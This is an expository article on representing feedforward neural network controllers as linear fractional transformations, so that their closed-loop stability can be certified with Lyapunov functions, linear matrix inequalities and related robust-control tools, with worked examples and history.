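# Linear fractional transformation representations of feedforward neural network controllers for robustness analysis

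## What are a neural network controller, a stability guarantee and a linear fractional transformation?

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes in the state of a physical system and outputs the input that steers it. For example, it might take in the angle and speed of a pendulum and output a motor torque. A stability guarantee is a proof that the controlled system settles where it should from every starting state in a stated set. A linear fractional transformation (LFT) is the input-output map of a feedback loop between a known linear part and a second block that holds everything else. A feedforward network fits this form exactly, with its weights in the linear part and its activation functions in the second block. Engineers can then analyze the network with robust control theory, the branch of control engineering that proves properties of systems whose equations are partly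 unknown.

### The plant, the network and the closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The simplest useful model of one is a linear time-invariant (LTI) system in discrete time:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

The state x(k) is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the plant at step k, and u(k) is the input. The matrices A and B are constant. Few real plants obey such an equation exactly, but most of the difficulty with neural networks appears even in this linear case.

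Under state feedback the controller computes the input from the present state alone, u(k) = π(x(k)). In a feedforward network the signal runs through the layers in one direction and leaves no memory behind. With two hidden layers, π consists of the equations

w₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), w₂ = φ(W₂w₁ + b₂), u = W₃w₂ + b₃

The W's are weight matrices and the b's are bias vectors. The function φ applies the same scalar activation function to each entry, for example tanh or the rectified linear unit max(0, v). The weights come from training, often by policy gradient (reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights towards higher reward) or by behavioural cloning, which imitates an existing controller. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) includes one example with a trained pendulum controller that maps a state with two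 entries to a single torque through two hidden layers of 32 tanh units each.

Connecting the two, each feeding the other, gives the closed loop:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B π(x(k))

An equilibrium is a state xₑ where the closed loop stays if it starts there, so xₑ = A xₑ + B uₑ with uₑ = π(xₑ). The region of attraction of xₑ is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to xₑ. Engineers usually want asymptotic stability, which means trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it. They also want to know how large the region of attraction is.

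### An example with one state

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k). With no input, the state grows by 20% at every step. Let the controller be about the smallest network there is, a single tanh unit with output weight −1:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k))

Zero is an equilibrium. From x = 3, the state approaches zero through 2.60, 2.14, 1.59, 0.99, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.02. From x = 5.1, it goes to 5.12, then 5.14, and keeps growing, because tanh never exceeds 1. The controller can therefore subtract at most 1 per step, while above x = 5 the plant adds more than 1. Two other equilibria lie just inside ±5, where 0.2x = tanh(x), and the region of attraction of zero is the open interval between them.

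Simulation alone cannot guarantee stability, for two reasons. First, each run covers a finite time. A run that starts at exactly x = 5 moves by less than 0.02 in its first 20 steps, so anyone who stopped there would conclude that the state had settled, but by step 50 it is past 9. Second, a simulation tests only finitely many starting states out of a continuum, which leaves the others unchecked unless something bounds the behaviour between the samples. Adding samples is of limited help, because a grid of 100 values per state already takes 100 million runs for a plant with four states. Simulation is still a good way to find bad controllers, because a single diverging run disproves stability. Yin and colleagues likewise note that Monte Carlo simulation, which uses randomly drawn starting states, can investigate stability but gives no formal guarantee of the kind that safety-critical uses need.

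### Lyapunov functions

The standard way to prove stability for infinitely many trajectories at once is to find a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. It works rather like energy, in that if it keeps falling until it reaches its minimum, there is no need to follow each trajectory separately.

In the example, V(x) = x² works. For any positive x below the upper equilibrium, 0.2x is less than tanh(x), so the next state is smaller than the current one. It is still positive because tanh(x) is less than x. By symmetry, negative states also move closer to zero without crossing it. Hence x² falls at every step from any nonzero state in the interval. This argument covers every state in the interval, which no number of simulation runs could do.

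With several states the usual candidate is quadratic,

V(x) = (x − xₑ)ᵀ P (x − xₑ)

where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, which means that vᵀPv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. Suppose that from every state in this ellipsoid V falls by at least some small fixed multiple of the squared distance to xₑ. A trajectory that starts inside can then never leave, since leaving would require V to rise above 1. Because V cannot fall for ever, the distance must shrink to zero. The whole ellipsoid therefore belongs to the region of attraction. It is an inner approximation: the true region may be larger and have some quite different shape, and the proof is silent about states outside the ellipsoid.

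For a purely linear closed loop x(k+1) = A x(k), V decreases everywhere exactly when the matrix AᵀPA − P is negative definite, and such a P exists if and only if the loop is stable. Lyapunov proved the continuous-time version in about 1890. With a neural network controller, the change in V also depends on π(x), which contains 64 tanh functions in the pendulum example. A stability proof must show that this change is negative at every point of the ellipsoid. A sketch of the graph is enough to check this with one state, but not with more states and units, so it helps to separate the part of the problem that linear algebra can handle from the part that it cannot.

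### The linear fractional transformation

The LFT makes that separation. Let M be a known matrix, cut into four pieces, and let D be the block that contains whatever is unknown or awkward. An external input r enters M and an output y leaves it. M also sends a signal p to the block, which returns q:

p = M₁₁ q + M₁₂ r

y = M₂₁ q + M₂₂ r

q = D p

If D is itself a matrix, substituting the third equation into the first gives p = (I − M₁₁D)⁻¹ M₁₂ r. Putting this into the second gives y = F(M, D) r, with

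F(M, D) = M₂₂ + M₂₁ D (I − M₁₁ D)⁻¹ M₁₂

This is the general LFT. Setting D = 0 leaves M₂₂, the nominal map from input to output, and the other three pieces of M describe how the block disturbs it. (The formula closes the loop around the upper left piece of M. Doyle, Packard and Zhou (1991), in *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ*, also give the mirror-image version, which closes it around the lower right.)

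The word "fractional" makes more sense when every piece is a number. Write δ for the block and m₁₁, m₁₂, m₂₁, m₂₂ for the pieces, and the formula becomes

F = (m₂₂ + (m₁₂m₂₁ − m₁₁m₂₂) δ) / (1 − m₁₁δ)

which is one linear expression in δ divided by another. The denominator comes from the feedback: m₁₁ carries the block's output back to its own input, and if m₁₁ = 0 the fraction disappears.

When the denominator is zero, the loop equations do not have exactly one solution. For example, with m₁₁ = 0.5, m₁₂ = m₂₁ = 1 and m₂₂ = 0, F = δ/(1 − 0.5δ). The loop multiplies its input by 2 at δ = 1 and by 38 at δ = 1.9. At δ = 2 the loop equations reduce to p = p + r, which has infinitely many solutions if r = 0 and none otherwise. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call the equations well-posed if every input has exactly one solution. For a matrix block D, this holds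 exactly when I − M₁₁D has an inverse. If D is a nonlinear function, as it will be for a neural network, the inverse in the formula no longer has its literal meaning, but the three loop equations still apply, and we can still ask whether they have exactly one solution.

### Why robust control collects the trouble in one block

Engineers used the LFT for plants whose coefficients they knew only roughly before they applied it to neural networks. Suppose the mass in a mechanical system is m = m₀(1 + 0.1δ), where m₀ is the nominal mass and δ lies between −1 and 1, so the true mass is within 10% of nominal. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the model contains the factor 1/(m₀(1 + 0.1δ)). This factor is an LFT in δ, with m₂₂ = 1/m₀, m₁₁ = −0.1 and m₁₂m₂₁ = −0.1/m₀. Packard and Doyle treat a mass-spring-damper system this way. The mass, damping and stiffness are all uncertain, so the three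 unknowns go on the diagonal of a 3 × 3 block and the known numbers go into M.

Any rational function of the unknown numbers that is finite when they are all zero has an LFT, though the same unknown may have to appear several times on the diagonal. *On the equivalence between functionally affine LPV state-space representations and LFT models* (Petreczky, Alkhoury and Mercère, 2025) uses this fact in its construction. Interconnections of LFTs are also LFTs. If three components each have an uncertain block, an engineer can redraw the diagram so that the known parts merge into one matrix and the three blocks line up along the diagonal of one larger block. Schuster (2023), in *Robust Stability and Performance Analysis for MIMO Systems*, describes the uncertain parts as "pulled out" of the system.

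A proof that uses only the fact that δ lies between −1 and 1 holds for every plant in that range. The same method works for functions that are known exactly but are hard to handle, such as tanh. A proof that uses only an inequality that tanh satisfies can, in principle, handle 64 tanh functions as easily as one. But the proof must also cover every other function that satisfies the inequality, including functions that would make the loop unstable, so a test of this kind can fail on a controller that is in fact stable. The gap between what is stable and what the test can prove stable is called conservatism, and much of the research on these methods aims to narrow it.

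### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

What remains is to find P, and here a computer does the work. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is the requirement that a symmetric matrix which depends linearly on the unknowns be positive definite:

S₀ + t₁S₁ + … + tₘSₘ > 0

The matrices S₀ to Sₘ are given, the numbers t₁ to tₘ are unknown, and "> 0" means positive definite. Versions with "< 0" or "≥ 0" are also called LMIs. The Lyapunov condition AᵀPA − P < 0 is an LMI because A is known and the entries of P appear only to the first power. For a plant with four states, P has ten independent entries, so m = 10.

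Linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) can also express nonlinear conditions. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with ones on its diagonal and t in the other two places is linear in t, but it is positive definite exactly when t² < 1, which is a quadratic inequality. The Schur complement generalizes this example and lets engineers write many nonlinear conditions as LMIs, including the condition that an ellipsoid lies between two parallel planes.

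A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. In *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) call it by an older name, the eigenvalue problem, and note that it becomes a linear program when all the matrices are diagonal.

These problems are convex, so computers can solve them reliably. If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of the two. Unlike in training the network, a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. The ellipsoid algorithm, which Boyd and colleagues describe for its simplicity, shows how convexity helps. It starts with an ellipsoid in the space of unknowns that is large enough to contain a solution, and tests the centre. If the matrix at the centre is not positive definite, some vector v shows this, and because the matrix is linear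 in the unknowns, the same v rules out every candidate on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats. With m unknowns, the volume after k steps is at most e^(−k/2m) times the original volume, so with ten unknowns it shrinks by a factor of at least 2.7 every 20 steps.

In practice, solvers use interior-point methods, which are much faster and which Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended to LMIs in 1988. These methods add a penalty that becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted set, and take Newton steps inside the set. If an LMI has no solution, a second matrix exists that proves this, so one can check a negative answer too. Boyd and colleagues consider a control problem solved once someone has reduced it to an LMI. Solvers compute with rounded numbers, which can make strict inequalities unreliable, so Yin and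 colleagues require a small margin, replacing "< 0" with "≤ −0.000001 I".

### The method in outline

The method of Yin and colleagues has three steps. It first rewrites the network exactly as a fixed matrix of weights and biases in feedback with a block that contains only the activation functions. It then replaces the activations with quadratic inequalities that they satisfy near the equilibrium. Finally, it solves a semidefinite program for a matrix P whose Lyapunov function decreases whenever those inequalities hold, choosing P to make the ellipsoid large. In the one-state example, tanh(x) lies between 0.204x and x when |x| ≤ 4.9, so each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.2 and 0.996, and the state must shrink to zero.

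## How is a feedforward network rewritten as a linear map in feedback with its activations?

The rewriting is mostly a matter of naming and regrouping terms. The layer equations in the previous section have the form φ(Wx + b), with no separate symbol for the pre-activation, Wx + b, which is the input to the activation function. If we give it a symbol, we can put the multiplications and additions into one matrix and the activation functions into a separate block.

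### The interconnection matrix

For a network with ℓ hidden layers, write vᵢ for the pre-activations of layer i and wᵢ for its outputs, with w₀ = x:

vᵢ = Wᵢ wᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and wᵢ = φ(vᵢ), for i = 1, …, ℓ

u = Wₗ₊₁ wₗ + bₗ₊₁

Stack v₁ to vₗ into one long vector v, and w₁ to wₗ into another, w. The activation equations become w = φ(v), where φ still acts on each entry separately. This is the activation block. Every remaining equation gives u, or some part of v, as weights times entries of x and w plus a constant, so a single matrix can hold them all:

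(u, v) = N (x, w, 1)

The last input is the constant 1, which brings in the biases. Yin and colleagues arrange the interconnection matrix N as follows, with a row for each signal that N produces and a column for each signal that it takes in:

| | x | w₁ | w₂ | … | wₗ₋₁ | wₗ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | Wₗ₊₁ | bₗ₊₁ |
| v₁ | W₁ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | b₁ |
| v₂ | 0 | W₂ | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | b₂ |
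| v₃ | 0 | 0 | W₃ | … | 0 | 0 | b₃ |
| ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋱ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ |
| vₗ | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | Wₗ | 0 | bₗ |

Each block of N is named for the signals it connects. N_uw maps w to u, N_vw maps w to v, N_ux and N_vx map x to u and v, and N_ub and N_vb are the bias columns. N in feedback with φ is an LFT as defined in the previous section, where φ is the block D, v is its input p, w is its output q, and N_vw is M₁₁. For the pendulum controller, with two states and 64 tanh units, N has 65 rows and 67 columns. At most 1,185 of its 4,355 entries are weights or biases, and the rest are zeros.

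The rewriting is exact, so the loop of N and φ gives the same u as the original network for every x, including states far from the training data. A linearization, by contrast, replaces the network by its tangent at one point and is accurate only near that point. N does not depend on the activation function, so replacing tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU) while keeping the same weights would change only φ.

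### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one state, two ReLU units in its first hidden layer and one in its second. The first-layer weights are W₁ = (1, −1), written as a column, with biases b₁ = (0, 0.5). The second layer has W₂ = (0.5, 0.25), the output weight is W₃ = −2, and the other biases are zero. If v₁₂ denotes the pre-activation of the second unit in layer 1, and so on, N is a 4 × 5 matrix:

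| | x | w₁₁ | w₁₂ | w₂₁ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| v₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v₂₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 1, ordinary layer-by-layer evaluation gives first pre-activations of 1 and −0.5, so the first layer outputs 1 and 0. The second layer receives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 and passes it on unchanged, so the output is u = −2 × 0.5 = −1.

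We can check the loop with w = (1, 0, 0.5). Multiplying N by (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 1) gives (−1, 1, −0.5, 0.5). The last three entries are v, and applying the ReLU to them gives the original w, (1, 0, 0.5). All the loop equations therefore hold, again with u = −1.

Working through the other states in the same way shows that this network is piecewise linear. It outputs −x when x is above 0.5, −0.25 − 0.5x when x is between 0 and 0.5, and −0.25 + 0.5x when x is negative.

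### Why the loop has exactly one solution

The check started from a value of w that was already known. Without it there seems to be a circle, because v depends on w and w depends on v:

w = φ(N_vx x + N_vw w + N_vb)

For a feedforward network, the loop is well-posed because N_vw is strictly block lower triangular. Its only nonzero blocks, W₂ to Wₗ, lie just below the diagonal. The first block row is zero, so v₁ depends on x alone. Then v₁ determines w₁, which determines v₂, and so on to the last layer, so solving the loop is the same as running the ordinary forward pass. This argument doesn't rely on any property of φ, so it holds for any activation function, even a discontinuous one.

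A strictly block triangular matrix is also nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero. Here (N_vw)^ℓ = 0, because each multiplication by N_vw moves a signal one layer forward, and after ℓ moves no layers remain. As a result, we can find w without working layer by layer. Starting from any guess, repeatedly substituting w into the right-hand side gives the exact answer in ℓ rounds. In the example at x = 1, starting from w = (0, 0, 0), the first round gives (1, 0, 0) and the second gives (1, 0, 0.5), which further rounds leave unchanged.

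An older form of the representation replaces the activations with a diagonal matrix D of variable gains. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, define this form as well-posed if the matrix corresponding to I − N_vw D is invertible for all admissible gains. For a feedforward network, this matrix is block triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 for any gains and this form is also well-posed.

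### Networks whose hidden units feed back on one another

N_vw has room for many more connections than a feedforward network uses. In the pendulum controller it is a 64 × 64 matrix in which only one 32 × 32 block, W₂, can be nonzero. An implicit network may use the whole matrix, so that any hidden unit can feed any other, or itself. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, describe such networks by a fixed-point equation for one vector of hidden units, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, put them in charge of a plant:

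η = φ(Wη + Uy + b)

u = Ky + Vη + d

The vector y is the controller's measurement, which is x under state feedback, and η is the vector called w above. The matrices W, U, V and K correspond to N_vw, N_vx, N_uw and N_ux, but without the layered pattern of zeros.

Without that pattern, well-posedness is not guaranteed. For example, a ReLU unit that feeds its output back to itself with weight 2 satisfies η = max(0, 2η + c), where c collects the input and the bias. If c = −1, both η = 0 and η = 1 are solutions, and if c = 1, there are none. A controller containing this unit would have more than one possible output in some states and no output in others.

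Calafiore and El Ghaoui rule this out with a condition on the size of the weights. They assume that the activation function never increases a difference, |φ(r) − φ(s)| ≤ |r − s|, which is true of tanh and the ReLU. The network is then well-posed if

λ_pf(|W|) < 1

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The number λ_pf is the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue, the real, non-negative eigenvalue of a non-negative matrix that no other eigenvalue exceeds in modulus. To see why the condition works, put two guesses η and η′ through the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation. The two results differ, entry by entry, by at most |W| |η − η′|. When λ_pf(|W|) is below 1, one can weight the hidden units so that the largest weighted difference shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time. Repeated substitution therefore converges, and it converges to the same point from every guess.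 In a feedforward network |W| is nilpotent, so λ_pf(|W|) = 0.

By the same reasoning, Calafiore and El Ghaoui show that a change in y changes the controller output u by at most |K| + |V| (I − |W|)⁻¹ |U| times as much. For the small ReLU network, this bound is 1.5, but the network's steepest slope is 1. The bound is larger because it adds the effects of the two first-layer units, which are both active only between 0 and 0.5, where their effects partly cancel.

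Taking absolute values also makes the well-posedness condition stricter than necessary. A ReLU unit that feeds itself with weight −3 has exactly one solution for every c, namely c/4 if c is positive and 0 otherwise, yet it fails the test because |−3| is greater than 1. El Ghaoui and colleagues point out that the condition is conservative, since with ReLUs a triangular W is well-posed exactly when all its diagonal entries are below 1, however negative they are. However, simple repeated substitution may not find the solution for the unit with weight −3. With c = 1 and a starting value of 0, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

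Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give a test that keeps the signs. It asks for a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ > 0

For a single ReLU unit, the matrix inequality requires a weight below 1, which is the exact condition for a unique solution. To prove uniqueness in general, suppose the network had two solutions that differ by Δη. Their pre-activations then differ by WΔη. Since the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, each unit i satisfies Δηᵢ((WΔη)ᵢ − Δηᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding these products with the weights in Λ gives Δηᵀ Λ (WΔη − Δη) ≥ 0. The matrix inequality makes the same expression negative unless Δη = 0, so the two solutions coincide. The test is an LMI in Λ, and every feedforward network passes it, since Λ can give each later layer as small a weight as necessary. *Robust Implicit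 Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) takes a related route and also arrives at a condition less strict than the Perron–Frobenius one.

Implicit networks have more parameters than feedforward networks with the same number of hidden units, which El Ghaoui and colleagues count as greater capacity. But an implicit controller has to solve a fixed-point equation at every time step, and ordinary backpropagation no longer yields the gradients for training. Implicit networks are useful for analyzing feedforward controllers mainly because they include feedforward networks as a special case, so a stability certificate derived for implicit controllers also applies to feedforward ones.

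### Skip connections, convolutions and gates

Other architectures fill different blocks of N. A skip connection carries a signal forward past one or more layers. If it starts at a hidden layer, it puts a nonzero block further below the diagonal of N_vw. N_vw stays strictly block triangular, so the forward pass still solves the loop. If it starts at the input, it fills a block of N_vx. El Ghaoui and colleagues write out the standard residual block, φ(x + W₂φ(W₁x)), which only adds an identity matrix in the row for v₂ and the column for x.

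A skip connection from the state to the output makes N_ux nonzero and adds linear feedback to the network. It corresponds to the term Ky in an implicit controller. An engineer who already has a linear controller could use it as the skip connection and train the rest of the network to correct it.

A convolutional layer is a linear map whose matrix repeats the same few weights along its diagonals. In an example from El Ghaoui and colleagues, a 2 × 2 kernel slides over a 3 × 3 image to produce a 2 × 2 result. The matrix maps nine inputs to four outputs and has 16 nonzero entries with only four distinct values. N can contain such a matrix like any other. It can also include batch normalization, which rescales signals by their average and spread in the training data. These statistics are constant after training, so the operation is a fixed multiplication and addition.

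Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers, so it doesn't fit directly into the activation block used here, which acts on one entry at a time. El Ghaoui and colleagues treat it as a block with several inputs. Alternatively, the identity max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) expresses the larger of two numbers using one ReLU unit and a skip connection. Finding the largest of four numbers this way takes three ReLU units.

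Gated networks are harder to write in this form. Long short-term memory networks and gated recurrent units, two common kinds of network with memory, multiply one signal by another to control how much of the past they keep. Hilgert and Schwung show that these products do not reduce to an affine map followed by scalar activations. They propose a modified gated unit that does, and report that it predicts as accurately as the standard ones on NASA's CMAPSS benchmark. El Ghaoui and colleagues write gated networks as implicit models by allowing the nonlinear block to take several inputs at once. This keeps the feedback form, but the inequalities for functions of one variable, on which the stability tests in this field mostly rely, no longer apply.

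### Biases and the shift to an equilibrium

Stability proofs are about the state's distance from an equilibrium, and the network's biases affect where the equilibrium is and whether there is one. If the small ReLU network controls the plant from the previous section, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), the state changes by 0.2x + π(x) at each step. This change is negative for every x, so the closed loop has no equilibrium and the state decreases forever from any starting point.

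One remedy is to omit the biases. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) does this so that the controller does not shift the equilibrium, since π(0) = 0 when φ(0) = 0 and there are no biases. However, omitting the biases restricts which controllers the network can represent. A tanh network without biases is an odd function, so reversing the sign of the state always reverses the sign of the output. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the state always doubles the output, so the output cannot level off as the state grows.

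Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs*, keep the hidden-layer biases and adjust only the output bias. Their tanh network controls an unstable process along a line by acting at one end, and they use the same matrix N as Yin and colleagues. They set the output bias to −Wₗ₊₁wₗ, with wₗ evaluated at x = 0, so that the network outputs zero there. In the small ReLU network, the last hidden unit outputs 0.125 at x = 0, so the output bias should be 0.25. This makes zero an equilibrium of the closed loop, but not a stable one, because each step multiplies a state just above zero by 0.7 and a state below zero by 1.7.

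The general method leaves every bias alone and changes the coordinates instead. First find an equilibrium state xₑ with input uₑ, and run xₑ through the network to obtain the corresponding vₑ and wₑ inside it. Then write x̃ = x − xₑ, and likewise for the other signals. The equilibrium satisfies the network equations too, and subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the bias column:

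ũ = N_ux x̃ + N_uw w̃

ṽ = N_vx x̃ + N_vw w̃

w̃ = φₑ(ṽ), where φₑ(ṽ) = φ(vₑ + ṽ) − φ(vₑ)

The weights are the same as before. The biases still matter because they help determine vₑ, which is now part of the activation block. In the corrected ReLU network, vₑ = (0, 0.5, 0.125) at x = 0, so the three shifted activations are max(0, ṽ₁₁), max(−0.5, ṽ₁₂) and max(−0.125, ṽ₂₁). At x = 1 they output 1, −0.5 and 0.375, which gives u = −0.75, the same value as evaluating the corrected network layer by layer. The three units shared one activation function before the shift, but now each has a different one, with its corner at a different distance from the equilibrium. Any inequality that describes a unit closely has to account for that distance.

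If the loop has several equilibria, each has its own shifted activations. In the earlier example with a single tanh unit, φₑ for the equilibrium at zero is tanh itself, with slope 1 at the origin. At the upper equilibrium, just below 5, tanh is nearly flat, so φₑ barely changes with small deviations. These deviations grow by almost 20% per step, about as fast as they would with no controller.

The shift also handles activation functions that are nonzero at v = 0, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which equals 0.5 there, because φₑ(0) = 0 by construction. Calafiore and El Ghaoui use the same subtraction for implicit controllers. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) applies it to a class of nonlinear loops after moving all their nonlinearities into one block.

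### Joining the network to the plant

The plant equation keeps its form in the new coordinates, x̃(k+1) = A x̃(k) + B ũ(k), because the equilibrium satisfies it as well. Substituting the expression for ũ removes the input and leaves

x̃(k+1) = (A + B N_ux) x̃(k) + B N_uw w̃(k)

ṽ(k) = N_vx x̃(k) + N_vw w̃(k)

w̃(k) = φₑ(ṽ(k))

The first two lines are a single LTI system with input w̃ and output ṽ, and the third is the activation block that closes the loop. This is a Lur'e system, meaning an LTI system in feedback with a memoryless nonlinearity. For the small ReLU network with the corrected bias, the first line is x̃(k+1) = 1.2 x̃(k) − 2 w̃₂₁(k). From x = 1, it gives 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, the same as the original equations.

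In *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) study the version with a single ReLU and note that the equation for v is implicit whenever the LTI system has a direct path from w to v. Here that path is N_vw, which is zero for a network with one hidden layer and strictly block triangular for a deeper one. The plant does not change N_vw, since u(k) affects the state only at the next step, so the closed loop is well-posed because the network is. N does not involve time, so the same construction works in continuous time with the derivative of x̃ in place of x̃(k+1), which is how Biazetto and colleagues use it.

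Often the controller receives only some measurements y = Cx instead of the whole state, so N_vx is replaced by N_vx C and N_ux by N_ux C. A network without memory may then perform poorly, because measurements from a single time step may not reveal, for example, an object's speed. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, therefore give the controller its own state. Stacking this state under the plant's state produces a larger LTI system of the same kind.

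Their plant model assumes no direct path from u to y. An accelerometer on a cart, for example, violates this assumption because it responds at once to the force that the controller applies. With such a sensor, the last hidden layer affects u, u affects y, and y affects the first hidden layer, all at the same instant. The forward pass is then circular, and N_vw gains an extra block that makes it no longer triangular. Suppose the original small ReLU network, without the bias correction, receives y = x − u. When x = 1, a measurement above 0.5 would make u = −y and hence y = 1 + y, which is impossible, and the other two pieces of the network give no solution either. The same happens for every positive x. *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough* (2025) studies this problem in general. Without a direct path, y can be eliminated to leave an ordinary system of differential equations, but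 with one, y must solve an implicit equation that may have no solution or more than one.

In a plain feedforward network N_ux = 0, so the matrix that multiplies x̃(k) in the assembled equations is A, the matrix of the uncontrolled plant, and all the control passes through the activation block. If the plant is unstable and w̃ were always zero, the state would grow as though the controller had been switched off. A stability proof for an unstable plant therefore cannot succeed if its description of the activations also allows the zero function. The condition that each output lies between zero and its input, which tanh and the ReLU satisfy everywhere, allows the zero function. A linear term N_ux that stabilizes the plant by itself would remove this particular obstacle.

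The division between the linear part and the block is also partly a matter of choice. In the example with one tanh unit, the slopes that bound tanh for |x| ≤ 4.9 are 0.204 and 1. Their midpoint is 0.602, so we can write tanh(x) = 0.602x + r(x), where the remainder r(x) is at most 0.398|x| in size. The closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.598 x(k) − r(x(k))

which is a stable linear system with a limited disturbance. The worst case is the same as before, a factor of 0.598 + 0.398 = 0.996 per step. Biazetto and colleagues make this change for all the units of a network together. They have to invert I − N_vw c, where c is the diagonal matrix of midpoints, and for a feedforward network the inverse always exists because N_vw c is strictly block triangular as well.

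## Where does the representation come from?

Control engineers first wrote neural networks as LFTs to model plants. They trained a network on measurements of a plant, put it into LFT form and designed an ordinary linear controller for it. A few years later, engineers also put neural network controllers into LFT form.

### Neural models of plants

In the early 1990s, system identification and robust control did not fit together well. System identification estimates a model of a plant from recorded inputs and outputs, and its popular methods attributed every mismatch to additive noise. Robust control also needed to know how the plant itself might deviate from the model. Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle (1994), in *Nonlinear system identification using neural state space models*, tried to close this gap with an idea that they had introduced at a conference in 1993. Their simplest model predicts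 the plant's next state with one hidden layer:

x(k+1) = W₂ tanh(W₁x(k) + Wᵤu(k) + b)

To put this into LFT form, they divide each neuron's output by its own input. For a neuron with pre-activation v,

tanh(v) = γ(v) v, where γ(v) = tanh(v)/v and γ(0) = 1

The gain γ(v) always lies in (0, 1]. For example, it is 0.92 at v = 0.5, 0.48 at v = 2 and 0.1 at v = 10. The interval has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so γ = 0.5 + 0.5δ for some δ between −1 and 1, and

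tanh(v) = 0.5v + 0.5δv

The first term is linear and can join the known part of the model. The second is a perturbation, scaled so that δ has size at most 1. With all the neurons together, Γ₀ is the diagonal matrix of midpoints, S is the diagonal matrix of half-widths, and Δ has the δ's on its diagonal:

x(k+1) = W₂Γ₀ q(k) + W₂S p(k)

q(k) = W₁x(k) + Wᵤu(k) + b

p(k) = Δ q(k)

Δ now has the same form as the block of uncertain masses and stiffnesses in the mechanical example, so an engineer could use the model directly in existing robust control software. The nominal plant is the linear system with state matrix W₂Γ₀W₁, and the task is to find a linear controller that works for every admissible Δ.

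The gain form differs from the form with the matrix N, which keeps tanh itself as the block. The gain form is exact if each δ depends on v as tanh requires, but a proof that treats δ as an unknown number uses only its range. Suppose an activation function equals v up to v = 1 and drops to zero beyond that. Its gain is always 0 or 1, so the proof has to cover this function as well as tanh. If the activation itself is the block, one can still choose which inequality to use, and an inequality that limits the slope between any two points would rule out the jump.

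The gain form also describes every neuron relative to v = 0, which causes a problem when the network has biases. If a neuron has v = 1 at the equilibrium, its true output there is 0.76, but the perturbed model allows any output from 0 to 1. The model therefore does not determine where the equilibrium is. Suykens and colleagues treat the biases as a constant disturbance acting on the plant.

Suykens and colleagues also considered narrower intervals for the gains. They trained a model on 1,000 data points from a simulated plant with hysteresis and recorded the smallest gain that each neuron reached. These ranged from 0.06 to 0.89 in the network for the state and from 0.02 to 0.63 in the network for the output. The gains of the two neurons that processed the noise never fell below 0.99, so these neurons were almost linear, which matches the true plant, where noise enters linearly. The width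 of the intervals therefore gives some indication of how nonlinear a plant is. However, only the full interval, with its midpoint of 0.5, gives rigorous results, because a narrower one depends on which inputs and states occur. They did not design a controller for this model.

### NLq theory

The same three researchers went on to study the stability of such networks directly, and published global stability criteria for multilayer recurrent networks in 1995. They called their framework NLq theory, after the q alternating nonlinear and linear layers through which the state passes in each time step. Without external inputs, an NLq system is

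x(k+1) = Γ₁V₁ Γ₂V₂ … Γ_qV_q x(k)

The V's are constant matrices, and the Γ's are diagonal matrices of gains between 0 and 1 that may depend on the state. A gain fixed at 1 represents a linear connection. A neural model of a plant in feedback with a neural controller also fits this form, so the theory covers it too.

The main stability criterion is easiest to see with one layer, x(k+1) = ΓVx(k). Take a diagonal matrix D with positive entries and measure the state by the length of Dx. Diagonal matrices can change places in a product, so

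D x(k+1) = Γ (DVD⁻¹) D x(k)

Multiplying by Γ cannot lengthen a vector. If the largest singular value of DVD⁻¹ is below 1, the length of Dx shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, whatever the gains are. That length is therefore a Lyapunov function, and every trajectory converges to zero. We can find D by solving the LMI VᵀD²V − D² < 0, with the entries of D² as unknowns.

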